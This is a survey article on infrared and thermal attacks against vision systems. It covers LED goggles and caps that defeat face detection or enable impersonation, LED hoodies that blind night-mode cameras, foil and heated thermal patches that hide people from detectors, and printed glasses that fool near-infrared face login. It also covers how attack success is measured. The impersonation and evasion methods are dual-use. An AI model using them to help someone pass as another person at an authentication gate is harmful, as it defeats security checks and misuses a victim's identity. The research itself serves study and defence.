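# Infrared and thermal attacks on cameras and detectors

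## How cameras record near-infrared light and heat, and how attacks are scored

Infrared attacks make computer vision fail by changing what a camera records at wavelengths that people cannot see. Researchers have used them against face recognition, programs that find pedestrians and vehicles in video, and classifiers that read traffic signs for cars. Their tools include light-emitting diodes (LEDs), lasers, inks, tapes, foil, insulating patches and heated clothes. An attacker can change the scene in front of the camera without breaking into the computer behind it.

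The word "infrared" covers two quite different kinds of radiation. Near-infrared light, with wavelengths of roughly 750 to 1,000 nanometres, lies just beyond red and behaves much like visible light. It comes from the sun or a lamp, bounces off objects and enters the lens. Thermal infrared, at about 8 to 14 micrometres, has wavelengths some ten times longer, and objects emit it themselves because they are warm. Wien's law gives the wavelength at which a warm body radiates most strongly, in metres, as 0.0029 divided by its temperature in kelvin. For a surface at 30 °C that is about 9.6 micrometres, and the same surface emits practically nothing at 850 nanometres. Attacks on the two bands therefore have to be designed separately. An LED that floods a webcam with near-infrared shows up in a thermal image only through its own warmth, and a patch that looks cold to a thermal camera may look unremarkable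 to a webcam.

### Near-infrared in ordinary cameras

Humans can see light up to a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, but the silicon sensors in ordinary cameras detect it up to about 1,000, according to *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026), a paper on traffic signs. Silicon alone cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of tiny red, green and blue filters covers the pixels, and each pixel measures only the brightness of the light that passes through its own filter. These filters separate the visible colours well, but all three kinds let near-infrared through. *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (Niu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared the sensitivity curves of three colour cameras and found that the red, green and blue curves almost coincide in the near-infrared.

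The image's appearance depends on the mixture of light. If near-infrared is the only light, the three colour channels record nearly the same values and the image is grey. If there is also daylight, the near-infrared adds a tint, which Kühr and colleagues describe as red, purple or magenta depending on the sensor. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues found that an infrared lamp of fixed power and position changed the red channel most. They estimated a separate scaling factor for each channel at each level of ambient light, because the same lamp has less effect in bright surroundings.

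Most colour cameras have an IR-cut filter, a piece of coated glass in front of the sensor that blocks near-infrared and passes visible light, roughly 400 to 700 nanometres. The filter prevents near-infrared light from distorting colours, which can make some shirts look purple. It is also the obvious defence against near-infrared attacks, but two important groups of cameras operate without the filter at least part of the time.

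According to Zimmer and colleagues, many vehicle makers leave out the infrared-blocking filter because it costs money, weakens the camera in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect. Security cameras use the filter by day and switch to night mode after dark, moving the filter aside and lighting the scene with their own near-infrared LEDs. These typically emit at around 850 nanometres, where silicon still responds and people see nothing. The LEDs usually sit in a ring around the lens, so the light travels out and back along almost the same path. In the resulting images, clothing loses most of its colour and much of its texture.

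An attacker can add near-infrared light to a scene or change how much of it a surface reflects. Added light can disturb any camera without an infrared-blocking filter if the source is bright enough to register against daylight. Changing a surface's near-infrared reflectance has little effect on a daytime colour image, where visible light dominates. It matters when most of the light in the image is near-infrared, as in night mode and in face recognition systems with their own infrared lamps.

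### Heat in thermal cameras

A thermal camera works in complete darkness because it records radiation that the scene emits, rather than visible light that the scene reflects. Usamentiaga, Venegas and colleagues (2014), in *Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement and Non-Destructive Testing*, give two reasons for choosing the 8 to 14 micrometre band: objects near ambient temperature radiate most strongly there, and air lets that radiation pass, whereas it absorbs nearly everything between 5 and 7.5 micrometres.

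A thermal image has one number per pixel, and software adds the colours seen in published versions afterwards. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of patches that change their thermal pattern, describes the raw image as a single-channel grey map of surface temperature and emissivity. Even a brightly coloured pattern largely disappears from this map if it is printed in ordinary ink, because the inked and bare parts of a shirt have nearly the same temperature and emissivity. Little fine texture remains, so a detector has to rely mostly on a warm silhouette with some variation inside it.

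Emissivity is the share, from 0 to 1, of the ideal heat radiation that a surface actually emits at its temperature. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, a proposal for patches assembled from different materials, use about 0.15 for polished aluminium and about 0.90 for industrial ceramics. An opaque surface reflects whatever share it does not emit, so a surface of emissivity 0.15 reflects 85% of the thermal radiation that arrives from its surroundings. The camera receives both parts:

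signal = ε × σ × T_object⁴ + (1 − ε) × σ × T_surroundings⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power), and the temperatures are in kelvin. Usamentiaga and colleagues add a term for the air between the object and the camera, and this term is close to zero over short distances.

A piece of foil at 30 °C, with an emissivity of 0.1 and surroundings at 10 °C, can appear on a thermal camera to be at only about 12 °C. A perfect emitter at 30 °C would give off about 479 watts per square metre, and the foil gives off a tenth of that, or 48. The surroundings send about 364 watts per square metre towards the foil, which reflects nine tenths of it, or 328. The camera therefore receives 376 watts per square metre in all. It cannot distinguish the emitted radiation from the reflected radiation, so unless someone has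 entered the foil's emissivity, it reports the apparent temperature, which is the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off the same total.

The same sum for the other two materials, and for a warmer room, gives these apparent temperatures:

| Surface, at a real 30 °C | Emissivity | In 10 °C surroundings | In 22 °C surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil | 0.10 | 12.2 °C | 22.8 °C |
| Polished aluminium | 0.15 | 13.3 °C | 23.2 °C |
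| Ceramic | 0.90 | 28.2 °C | 29.2 °C |

The contrast between foil and ceramic shrinks from 16 degrees to about 6 as the surroundings warm up, and it would vanish if they reached 30 °C. Huang and colleagues, however, keep only the emitted term, arguing that outdoors an object is usually warmer than its environment and its own emission dominates. They conclude that the relative contrast between materials does not depend on ambient temperature. Leaving out the reflected term makes little difference for ceramic but causes a large error for bare metal. Without it, polished aluminium at 30 °C would have an apparent temperature of about −84 °C. *VisionSIM* (2026), which describes a simulator for robot cameras, keeps both terms and explains that polished metal looks cold because it reflects cooler surroundings.

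The equation is an approximation. Its fourth power of temperature comes from adding up radiation over all wavelengths, as *Best Practices for Body Temperature Measurement with Infrared Thermography* explains, but a thermal camera registers only its own band. The equation also treats emissivity as constant, although it varies somewhat with wavelength. For temperatures as close together as those in the foil example, accounting for the camera's limited band changes the answer by at most about a tenth of a degree.

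An attacker can change the temperature of the outer surface with a heater or a layer of insulation. Foil or a special coating changes the surface's emissivity without changing its temperature.

### How detectors and face recognition decide

A detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. If the threshold is 0.5 and the best box around a pedestrian scores 0.48, the rest of the system receives no box for that pedestrian. An attack can therefore hide a person by pushing the best box's score below the threshold, without erasing the person from the image. A traffic-sign classifier in its simplest form has no threshold and reports whichever label scores highest, so the attacker has to make a wrong label score higher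 than the right one.

A face recognition network turns a photo of a face into a face embedding, a list of numbers. It is trained to produce similar embeddings for photos of the same person and dissimilar ones for photos of different people, so two photos match if their embeddings are close enough. Evasion, which face recognition papers call dodging, means moving the embedding away from the wearer's stored one. Impersonation means moving it close to a particular other person's. Impersonation is usually harder because it requires a specific change, while almost any large change is enough for evasion. The system must find a face in the picture before it can compute an embedding, so an attack can also succeed by preventing it from finding the face.

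An adversarial pattern is optimised to make a model err on images that contain it. A computer places an arbitrary pattern in training images, then repeatedly alters it to lower the model's score. In visible light, the pattern can be a full-colour print. In night mode or thermal images, it often has only two values, bright and dark or warm and cold, because the available materials can't produce more.

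How the computer finds the next alteration depends on its access to the model. With white-box access, it can use the model's internals to calculate which way to change each pixel to lower the score. With black-box access, it sees only the model's outputs and has to search. Niu and colleagues, for example, searched by repeatedly recombining a population of two-valued patterns and keeping those that lowered the detector's confidence. Black-box access is the more realistic assumption for an outsider, but it still assumes that the outsider can query the model, often thousands of times.

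Sometimes even that is unnecessary, because a pattern made against one model can also work against another, which is called transfer. How well a pattern transfers is hard to predict. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, optimised clothing against a detector that merges the visible and thermal images at the start. In simulation, the pattern hid the wearer from that detector in every case and from another detector of the same type in 95.4% of cases, but from a pair of separate visible and thermal detectors in only 1.0%.

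A pattern that works in one stored image may also fail as soon as the wearer turns or a cloud passes. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). The optimiser lowers the average score over many random changes of angle, distance and brightness, rather than the score for one view, so that the pattern cannot depend on any one of them. Researchers choose the ranges of these changes. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026), which tested ordinary visible patches, used rotations of up to 20 degrees either way and brightness changes of up to 10%.

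EOT narrows the gap between digital and physical results but doesn't close it, so it matters whether a result comes from a digital test, with the pattern pasted into stored images, or a physical test, with a real object in front of a camera. Attacks can be much weaker in physical tests. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digitally applied patches cut the average confidence of YOLOv3, a common detector, from 0.96 to 0.55, but patches from the same methods left it at 0.88 when printed and placed in the real scene. The attack by Zhu and colleagues lost less, going from a 99.6% success rate in simulation to 71.0% when filmed.

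### What a success rate measures

Most papers in the field report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images or targets on which the attack works. Each paper defines success in its own way, so rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

The confidence threshold is the biggest obstacle to comparing success rates across studies. Zhu and colleagues count a person as hidden if no box with a confidence of at least 0.6 covers them. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a shirt with heating pads, sets the threshold at 0.5. Chen and colleagues used 0.3 in their filmed tests. A person the detector scores at 0.55 therefore counts as hidden only by Zhu's standard, and one it scores at 0.45 counts as hidden by Zhu's and Long's standards but not by Chen's. Raising the threshold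 can increase an attack's measured success rate but never lower it, because it never turns a hidden person into a detected one.

Liang and colleagues measured how the threshold affects the success rate, using the same patches and images throughout. For one detector, a version of Grounding DINO, the rate rose from 3.6% at a threshold of 0.1 to 77.4% at 0.4. For another, YOLO11s, it rose only from 67.2% at 0.1 to 83.8% at 0.7. The size of the change depends on how each detector's scores are distributed, so no fixed correction can convert one paper's success rate into another's.

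The formulas differ too. Suppose a detector tested on 100 people finds 90 when they wear ordinary clothes and 30 when they wear adversarial ones. Zhu and colleagues divide the number missed in adversarial clothes by the total number of people, 70 out of 100, which gives 70%. Long and colleagues divide the drop in detections by the number found in ordinary clothes, 60 out of 90, which gives 67%. The gap is small here because the detector misses few people in ordinary clothes, and it widens as the detector misses more of them.

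Researchers also have to decide when a predicted box counts as being on the person. The common rule requires an overlap of at least 0.5, where overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover together. Under this rule, an attack succeeds if the box is missing or in the wrong place. When Liang and colleagues raised the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.9 for one model that always returns a box, the success rate of the same patch rose from 20.1% to 95.6%.

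An attack's reported success rate also depends on the conditions a paper averages over. One foil-and-tape patch by Chen and colleagues succeeded in 94% of cases indoors and 53% against an urban background, so the share of indoor footage can determine the overall success rate. The number of frames is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because an attack tends to succeed or fail together on successive frames of one person in one shirt. Zhu and colleagues scored 5,220 pairs of images, which is many for this field, but all of them came from five volunteers.

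Average precision (AP) avoids part of the problem because it covers a detector's behaviour over a range of thresholds instead of at a single one. It is a standard score from 0 to 100% for how well a detector finds objects without false alarms, and an attacker tries to lower it. AP and ASR measure different things, however, so they can rank detectors differently by how much an attack harmed them. In the digital tests by Chen and colleagues, AP fell to 14.4% for the detector Faster R-CNN and to 37.8% for YOLOv5, which suggests that Faster R-CNN was more vulnerable. But ASR was 59.6% for Faster R-CNN and 81.2% for YOLOv5, which suggests the opposite.

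Comparisons within one paper are safer, since the threshold and the footage stay the same. Chen and colleagues tested two earlier thermal patches by other researchers and got success rates of 24% and 21%, against 81% for their own design. Such comparisons may still be unfair to the older patches, because the researchers have their own method to promote and those patches may work better against other detectors or at other distances.

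A success rate also means little without a control, because detectors miss people for ordinary reasons, and covering part of a body makes a miss more likely whether or not the pattern is optimised. In the filmed tests by Zhu and colleagues, people in ordinary clothes evaded the detectors 9 to 20% of the time. People wearing a random pattern of the same materials evaded them 9 to 22% of the time, and people wearing the optimised clothing 61 to 79%. The materials alone therefore had almost no effect, and the improvement came from how they were arranged.

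Subtracting the control's result from the adversarial patch's can understate the effect of the pattern. Suppose a blank patch hides 40 people out of 100, and the adversarial patch hides those 40 and 40 more. Subtraction gives an effect of 40%, but the detector still found only 60 people behind the blank patch, and the pattern hid two thirds of them. Liang and colleagues therefore score a patch only on the images in which the detector still finds the person behind a plain grey patch of the same size and position.

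The right control for a thermal attack is a plain cold or warm area, because uniform foil already removes part of the silhouette. Chen and colleagues tried two kinds of control. Randomly placed patches reached only 5%, which makes the optimised patch's 81% seem due almost entirely to its design. But against a plain black square of equal size, the optimised patch scored 41% higher. If that gap held at the sizes where the optimised patch passed 80%, the plain square hid roughly 40 to 60% of people without any pattern.

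## Infrared LEDs worn near the face

Two research teams have built wearable devices that disturb cameras with near-infrared light. The Privacy Visor, a pair of goggles from Japan, shines light outwards at the camera so that software cannot find a face in the picture. The Invisible Mask, a cap with LEDs under its peak, shines spots of light onto the wearer's skin. Its designers also used it to avoid recognition, but their main aim was to make face recognition software mistake the wearer for a particular other person.

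### Goggles that shine at the camera

Japan's National Institute of Informatics (2012) announced the Privacy Visor in December 2012. Isao Echizen of the institute and Seiichi Gohshi of Kogakuin University wanted to protect people who end up in the background of a stranger's photo. If the photographer posts the picture online with its time and place attached, anyone with a face search tool can work out who was there.

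The goggles attack face detection, the step before recognition. Yamada, Gohshi and Echizen (2013), in *Privacy Visor*, designed them against the Viola–Jones method, the most common face detector of the time. This method moves a window across the picture and compares the average brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside it:

h = s(r₁) − s(r₂)

Here s(r₁) is the average brightness of a rectangle that is usually bright in a face, such as the bridge of the nose, and s(r₂) is the average brightness of one that is usually dark, such as an eye socket. A single comparison is weak evidence of a face, so the detector groups several into a stage and applies the stages one after another. A window becomes a face candidate only if it passes every stage. In one of the team's tests, the detector made 1,047 comparisons in 20 stages.

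An attacker therefore only has to make the window fail at one stage. Yamada and colleagues overlaid the rectangles of a trained detector and found that the dark ones clustered around the eyes and nose. LEDs can only brighten an area, so the team concentrated the light on those areas. With the LEDs on, the eye sockets no longer look darker than the nose, and h shrinks or turns negative.

The team photographed ten people without the goggles, with them switched off and with them switched on. They used one ordinary digital camera, at distances from 1 to about 20 metres, from straight ahead and from 10 and 20 degrees to the side. When people wore no goggles or had them switched off, the detector found all ten faces at distances below 16 metres from straight ahead and below 11 metres from 20 degrees to the side. When the LEDs were on, it found no faces at any distance or angle.

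The unlit goggles are a good control because they cover the same part of the face as the lit ones, so the light must have made the difference. However, in a close-up from the side, the software still found one candidate window on the lit face. It did not report a face there because it required at least two candidate windows of different sizes inside a larger one, and this candidate had no others inside it. A more lenient rule might have detected that face, but it would also have produced more false alarms elsewhere.

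The test conditions favoured the goggles. The room was at 67.5 lux, about as dim as a living room in the evening, so the LEDs had little visible light to compete with. The test used one camera and one detector, which relies on the contrasts that the goggles disturb. Later face detectors learn their own features from large collections of photos, and the 2013 result doesn't show how they would respond to the goggles.

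The inventors soon gave up the LEDs. *カメラの写りこみによるプライバシー侵害への対策* (2013; roughly, "Countermeasures against invasion of privacy by unintended capture on camera") describes two problems: the goggles needed a battery, and some digital cameras do not respond to near-infrared. Echizen told NII Today, in *Get Control of Personal Data Back in Our Hands* (2014), that the goggles had failed on professional cameras for the second reason.

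The replacement visor uses visible light. White material that reflects 91% of it covers areas the detector expects to be dark, and black material that reflects 0.7% covers areas it expects to be bright. Any camera that can photograph a face will record this pattern, but people can see it too. In a test with ten people at 1 to 22 metres, the detector found at least seven of them at every distance and angle when they wore nothing on their faces, and never more than one when they wore the visor.

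This version led to the product, which the Japanese trade agency JETRO says launched in 2016. *PrivacyVisor*, Echizen's poster about the product, describes a broader test in which six people wore a trial model in places ranging from dim interiors to bright daylight (110 to 19,500 lux). Android's built-in face detector found the face in 5 of 324 photos and drew a box in the wrong place in 23 more. The poster also reports that a research prototype did worse in the dim room, where the detector found up to 30% of wearers at some distances. None of these results is evidence that infrared light defeats face detection, since the visor sold in shops has no LEDs.

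### Spots of light on the wearer's own face

In *Invisible Mask*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018) used a cap with infrared LEDs pointed at the wearer's face. A camera records the light as pale purple spots on the face, but people nearby notice only some small lenses under the peak.

The cap evades recognition by flooding the face with near-infrared light. The software that crops and straightens the picture for the recognition network relies on landmarks such as the eyes and lips, and enough of this light keeps it from finding any. When one person wore the cap in front of a camera for five seconds, turning his head as far as he could, the software found no face in any frame.

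Zhou and colleagues report a 100% success rate for evasion, based on this one clip of one person. They describe no matching clip with the LEDs off, and landmark software often fails on a sharply turned head anyway, so the evidence comes mainly from the frames in which the wearer faced the camera. The researchers expected the wearer to need more or stronger LEDs in brighter surroundings, such as outdoors.

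Impersonation requires particular spots rather than a flood. To calculate them, Zhou and colleagues first needed a formula for what one LED does to a photo. They treated each spot as a circle that fades from its centre like a Gaussian, or bell curve:

brightness = s × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

In this formula, s is the brightness at the centre, d is the distance from the centre in the picture, and σ sets the size of the spot. Each spot is defined by four numbers, which are s, σ and the horizontal and vertical position of its centre. The optimiser could not change the colour, which was the same purple tint for every spot. The researchers derived the tint by photographing one person with and without the light, which raised the red, green and blue values in the ratio 0.0852 to 0.0533 to 0.1521. This ratio is specific to their camera. Zimmer and colleagues, using other equipment, found the strongest effect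 in red rather than blue.

The calculation starts with a photo of the attacker and one of the victim. The computer draws five spots on the attacker's face in the photo, computes the embeddings of both pictures and measures the distance between them. Adam, a standard optimisation method, then adjusts the spots round by round to shorten that distance. It has 21 numbers to adjust, four for each spot and one for overall strength, whereas an attacker who could edit the stored picture directly would have tens of thousands of pixel values. The 200 rounds took about half a second each, so the first answer was ready in under two minutes.

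### How far the light can move a face

Zhou and colleagues attacked FaceNet, a face recognition network that Google published in 2015. FaceNet measures how different two faces are by the squared distance between their embeddings, which ranges from 0 to 4. They used a threshold of 1.242, below which the system treats two photos as the same person.

Tests of the calculation used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of 13,233 photos of 5,749 people. Three volunteers served as attackers, supplying one photo each, and the people in the collection served as victims. The computed spots reduced the distance by an average of about 0.23 for each attacker.

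For an average pair, simple subtraction gives the outcome. A pair that starts at 1.40 ends at 1.17, below the threshold, and the system accepts the attacker as the victim. A pair that starts at 1.55 ends at 1.32 and fails. The dividing line is 1.242 + 0.23, or about 1.47. The measured success rates, however, do not fall from 100% to zero at that point:

| Distance before the attack | Reduction needed | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
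|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.242 to 1.40 | up to 0.158 | 74.7% | 76.0% | 73.1% |
| 1.40 to 1.55 | 0.158 to 0.308 | 48.1% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| 1.55 to 1.70 | 0.308 to 0.458 | 14.2% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

The light's effect on distance must vary a great deal from one pair of faces to another. About a quarter of the closest pairs failed, although none needed a reduction of more than 0.158, and 14 to 19% of the most distant pairs succeeded, although each needed at least 0.308. A uniform reduction of 0.23 would have produced neither result. An attacker therefore can't tell from the starting distance alone whether the attack can succeed against a particular victim, and has to run the calculation.

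The success rate of over 70% in the paper's abstract applies only to the closest group of pairs. Zhou and colleagues left out pairs that started more than 1.7 apart, reasoning that attackers working together would send whichever member looked most like the victim. That may be sensible for a gang, but 70% is therefore not the chance of passing as a randomly chosen stranger. These rates also come from a digital test, in which the computer added ideal spots to stored photos.

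### Four victims in the physical test

In the physical test, one volunteer tried to impersonate four victims. The researchers drew the victims at random from LFW photos that were already close to the volunteer's, at distances between 1.242 and 1.4. He had up to ten minutes per victim to reproduce the computed spots with the cap, and he got below the threshold all four times. Four successes are too few to show that the attack works on every victim this close. If three quarters of such pairs can succeed, as in the digital test, four successes in a row would happen about one time in three.

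The volunteer also had a lot of help setting the LEDs. When he set them by eye, the distance hardly fell. He then used the researchers' program, which compared his face with the light on and off and showed him how the real spots differed from the computed ones. After about five minutes the distance was much lower, but in one case it was still above the threshold. He finished by hand, moving the lights while he watched the distance on a screen. Sometimes he reached a lower distance than the computer had predicted, because real spots on a curved face are not the neat circles used in the formula.

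An attacker at a locked door or a border gate has no such display. The volunteer needed a working copy of the recognition system, loaded with the victim's photo, to see how close he was to a match. Zhou and colleagues think an attacker could realistically get a copy, because many developers use well-known pre-trained networks that the attacker could also download. The attacker loses this advantage if a company trains its own network or keeps its choice secret.

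The researchers also outline a black-box version of the attack. The attacker would change one of the 21 numbers slightly, query the system for the new distance, and repeat this for the other numbers to learn which way to adjust them. Each round would take 22 queries, so 200 rounds would take 4,400. The system would have to return a distance each time, whereas a phone only unlocks or stays locked. They did not test this version and say they do not know how much accuracy it would lose.

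The attack also handles movement poorly, because the calculation used a single photo of the attacker, without the random changes of angle and brightness that expectation over transformation would include. The volunteer calibrated the lights while sitting in front of a computer. The cap moves with the head, so the spots stay roughly in place on the skin, but the camera's view of them changes when the wearer turns. Such changes disrupt impersonation much more than evasion.

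### Light on skin and eyes

The number of volunteers was small for a medical reason. Zhou and colleagues divided the light output of one LED by the area it lit and estimated that the skin received up to 2,100 watts per square metre. They concluded that their spots were about 50% stronger than sunlight, using a figure of 1,413 watts per square metre, which applies above the atmosphere. Strong sun delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre at ground level, so a spot could be twice as intense as the sunlight people are exposed to.

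Zhou and colleagues feared that the cap could cause an effect like sunburn. Infrared LEDs do not emit the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn, but near-infrared light heats the skin and the eye. The eyes are at particular risk because people do not squint or look away from light they cannot see, and the cap's lamps sit a few centimetres above them. The volunteer rested for five minutes after every minute of exposure, a schedule that allows only ten minutes of use in an hour. The researchers did not establish whether longer use would injure the wearer.

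The goggles are likely to be much gentler to other people, at least at conversational distance. A person standing a metre away and facing all the LEDs at once would receive at most about 7 watts per square metre, based on the LED output that Yamada and colleagues list. That figure does not apply to the wearer, whose skin is close to the LEDs and their heat.

### Later attempts and the question of current systems

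Frearson and Nguyen (2020), working in Australia, tried to build a similar cap but had difficulty, as they describe in *Adversarial Attack on Facial Recognition using Visible Light*. They also targeted FaceNet, but assumed black-box access. They planned to search for the spot positions that most reduced a separate face detector's confidence, hoping the same spots would also disturb FaceNet.

A preliminary photo with the LEDs in arbitrary positions contradicted this hope. The detector's confidence that it contained a face fell by about 25%, while FaceNet's confidence that the face was Frearson's rose by about 15%. One photo cannot establish a rule, but it shows that light can make a face harder to detect without making it harder to recognise. The laptop's camera also had an IR-cut filter, so the cap worked only in dim surroundings. Frearson and Nguyen then switched to visible light, which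 gave up the original design's main advantage.

Frearson and Nguyen's difficulty with the filter seems to conflict with the earlier work. Zhou and colleagues had checked the laptops and phones around them, including a MacBook Pro and an iPhone 6s, and reported that every camera responded to infrared. Frearson and Nguyen also used a MacBook Pro. Both reports can be true, because a filter may block most near-infrared and still let through enough to show a bright LED. That remaining light may be too weak to change how a face appears in a well-lit room. Zhou and colleagues argued that filters were too expensive for ordinary cameras and would blind security cameras at night, but filtering remains the obvious defense against both the goggles and the cap.

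FaceNet was three years old when the cap appeared, and the 2020 attempt used it again, so neither experiment shows whether infrared spots would let someone impersonate another person to a current system. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers from 2016 to 2024 and finds that researchers have mostly attacked classic models. It lists infrared light among the established methods, alongside stickers, accessories and projected light. It also describes reliable transfer to commercial and confidential systems as an unsolved problem for physical attacks in general. An attacker without a copy of the target system would need that transfer to impersonate someone with infrared.

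### Hoodies, coats and glasses

Designers and artists have taken up the simpler idea of overwhelming the camera. Hackaday's *Testing IR Camera Blocking* describes an early attempt in which a member of the art group F.A.T. lined a hoodie with strong infrared LEDs, hoping that a halo of light would hide his head from surveillance cameras. He tried many combinations, but none worked.

The American artist Mac Pierce had more success in 2023 with the Camera-Shy Hoodie, which targets security cameras in night mode. In that mode the image depends on near-infrared light, so a strong source of it can drown out the rest of the picture. Pierce's LEDs also flash, so the camera keeps adjusting its exposure to a brightness that has already changed. According to Hackaday's *Adversarial IR hoodie lets you own the night in anonymity* (2023), the wearer's facial features almost disappear from the recording,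 at least in night mode.

Pierce (2023), in *The Camera-Shy Hoodie*, says that the hoodie is for night-mode cameras in low light and does not work in sunlight. Pierce also warns people not to stare at the LEDs and says that they can become uncomfortably hot. The evidence is a video demonstration, with no count of how often a detector or face recognition system failed. Blinding the camera also keeps a human viewer from identifying the wearer, which neither the goggles nor the cap was meant to do, but a guard who sees the flashing glare on the monitor will know that something is wrong.

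The German fashion label Urban Privacy has developed an LED coat called Urban Ghost. *Fashion Tech*, a project page from HTWK Leipzig, presents the label's collection as a defence against biometric analysis and night-vision security cameras. The page reports successful practical tests of the first prototypes but gives no test conditions or results. Yaacov (2026), in *Can fashion beat facial recognition?*, calls the label one of the most prominent in the field and cites experts who caution that the effect of such clothing depends on the surveillance system and the conditions.

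Some eyewear works without LEDs. Reflectacles are glasses that block, absorb or reflect the infrared light that certain cameras use to map a face. In a test for the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reporter wore them in front of a home security camera, which still sent its "human detected" alert. This is unsurprising, because the camera detects people and the glasses cover only the eyes. The glasses did stop her iPhone from recognising her and a colleague's Windows login from recognising the colleague. Both results are evasion, but wearers have little to gain from evading their own devices.

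In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such clothing "mostly security theater". He argues that there is no reason to trust it without serious testing, and that a software update could undo even a good test result. The second objection is strongest for printed patterns, which a detector can learn to ignore, but it also applies to the Privacy Visor's goggles, which disrupt the contrasts that one old detector relied on. It applies less to Pierce's hoodie, because no software update can restore detail that an overexposed sensor never recorded. A change to the camera could still defeat the hoodie, and the wearer couldn't tell.

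### Who has reason to hide a face

The privacy argument for these devices began with photos taken on other people's phones. In their Japanese paper, Yamada and colleagues point out that a security camera at least has an operator who manages the footage, whereas someone in the background of a stranger's photo has no control over its publication. They cite a Carnegie Mellon University experiment that identified about a third of its volunteers by comparing photos of them with pictures on Facebook. Echizen's later poster mentions FindFace, a Russian search service with half a million users, which in 2016 identified 70 of 100 people from photos.

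Makers of the newer garments worry more about the police and other operators of security cameras. Pierce told Vice, in *This Hacker Hoodie Uses Surveillance Camera Parts to Blind Surveillance Cameras*, that the ideal users would be people who want to protest without repercussions. Urban Privacy's founders also warn of false matches and racist classification by appearance. Yaacov describes British police expanding live face recognition, with plans for permanent cameras on London's Oxford Street. Yaacov also cites a poll in which about 60% of respondents saw the technology as another step towards a surveillance society.

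The same ability also creates security risks. Zhou and colleagues imagine a wanted criminal who walks past street cameras without setting off an alert, and a student who unlocks someone else's laptop in a library. Echizen acknowledges the first risk with his own visor. He told NII Today that places such as airports, which use face recognition to look for terrorists, would need rules against wearing it. A device that works against a tourist's phone may well work against a police camera too, because the LEDs emit the same light toward both.

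The strength of each case depends on what the device does. Evasion protects the wearer's own identity and is most useful against unattended cameras. It achieves little at a staffed gate, because the gate stays shut and a guard can ask the traveller to take off the cap. Impersonation could open the gate, but the privacy argument does not justify it because it uses somebody else's identity. The evidence for impersonation is also weaker, consisting of four successes by one volunteer who had a copy of the system in front of him.

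Echizen has suggested that people could wear the visor to signal that they refuse the use of their image, and that badges or accessories could specify which uses they allow. This would not require infrared light or defeating software, but it would work only with photographers and companies willing to respect the signal.

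## Infrared-absorbing ink against near-infrared face recognition

The LED goggles and caps disturb cameras that pick up near-infrared light by accident, but some face recognition systems use this light deliberately. These systems light the face with their own LEDs, often at 850 nanometres, and recognise the person from the resulting grey image. Because the system supplies the light, an attacker can change the image without a lamp. A material on the face that reflects less of the light than skin does will show up as a dark patch.

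### Why face login uses near-infrared

Microsoft explains in *Windows Hello face authentication* why Windows Hello, the face login built into Windows, uses near-infrared. Near-infrared images look much the same in a dark room as beside a window, because they do not depend on the room's light. Make-up and facial hair change them little. Photos and ordinary screens, which a thief might hold up to the camera, do not show a usable face in near-infrared.

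Other systems compare the near-infrared image with a colour photo, so an organisation can use the photos it already has instead of asking everyone to enrol again.

An IR-cut filter cannot protect any of these systems, because it would block the near-infrared light they rely on. With the filter, the camera would record nothing in a dark room and would work only as an ordinary visible-light camera in a bright one.

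Near-infrared cameras protect against many fakes, but not against laser-printed photos. George and Marcel (2025), in *The Invisible Threat*, presented masks, printed photos and tablet videos to two research systems and a commercial one, all of which match near-infrared images to colour photos. They set each system to accept one stranger in a thousand. The systems accepted 80 to 86% of the fakes as the person imitated when the camera used visible light, and 16 to 32% when it used near-infrared. Tablet screens and inkjet prints mostly failed in near-infrared, but laser prints stay visible, and the systems accepted 97 to 100% of them. The commercial vendor's separate fake detector caught every inkjet print and tablet video in near-infrared but missed 98% of the laser prints.

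### Glasses with a printed pattern

In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif (2023) altered a small part of a real face, using glasses with a grey pattern printed on the frames, rather than replacing the whole face with a printed photo of someone else's. They wanted to know whether near-infrared recognition is harder to fool than visible-light recognition. That seemed plausible because near-infrared images vary less and have one channel instead of three, which leaves an attacker fewer values to manipulate.

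The systems they attacked compare a near-infrared face with a gallery of colour photos, one per person, and name the person whose embedding is most similar. Cohen and Sharif had white-box access, so they could calculate how each pixel on the frames affected the similarities. For evasion, they maximised this difference:

similarity to the closest wrong person − similarity to the wearer

For impersonation, the pattern had to raise the similarity to the victim and lower the similarity to the wearer. The optimiser also added a penalty for every other person whose similarity came within 0.2 of the victim's, a margin that left room for losses in printing and filming. In digital tests against the most accurate model, optimising only for similarity to the victim worked in 84% of cases, and the full formula worked in 91%.

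The researchers also favoured smooth patterns and grey tones that would survive printing and near-infrared photography. They applied expectation over transformation to small shifts and rotations of the glasses, and used 20 photos of each wearer to cover changes in pose.

Three volunteers then wore the glasses in a dark room. Each volunteer had a separate pair for each goal and each of six models, and the researchers took ten photos per pair. Evasion succeeded in 177 of 180 photos (98%) and impersonation in 140 of 180 (78%).

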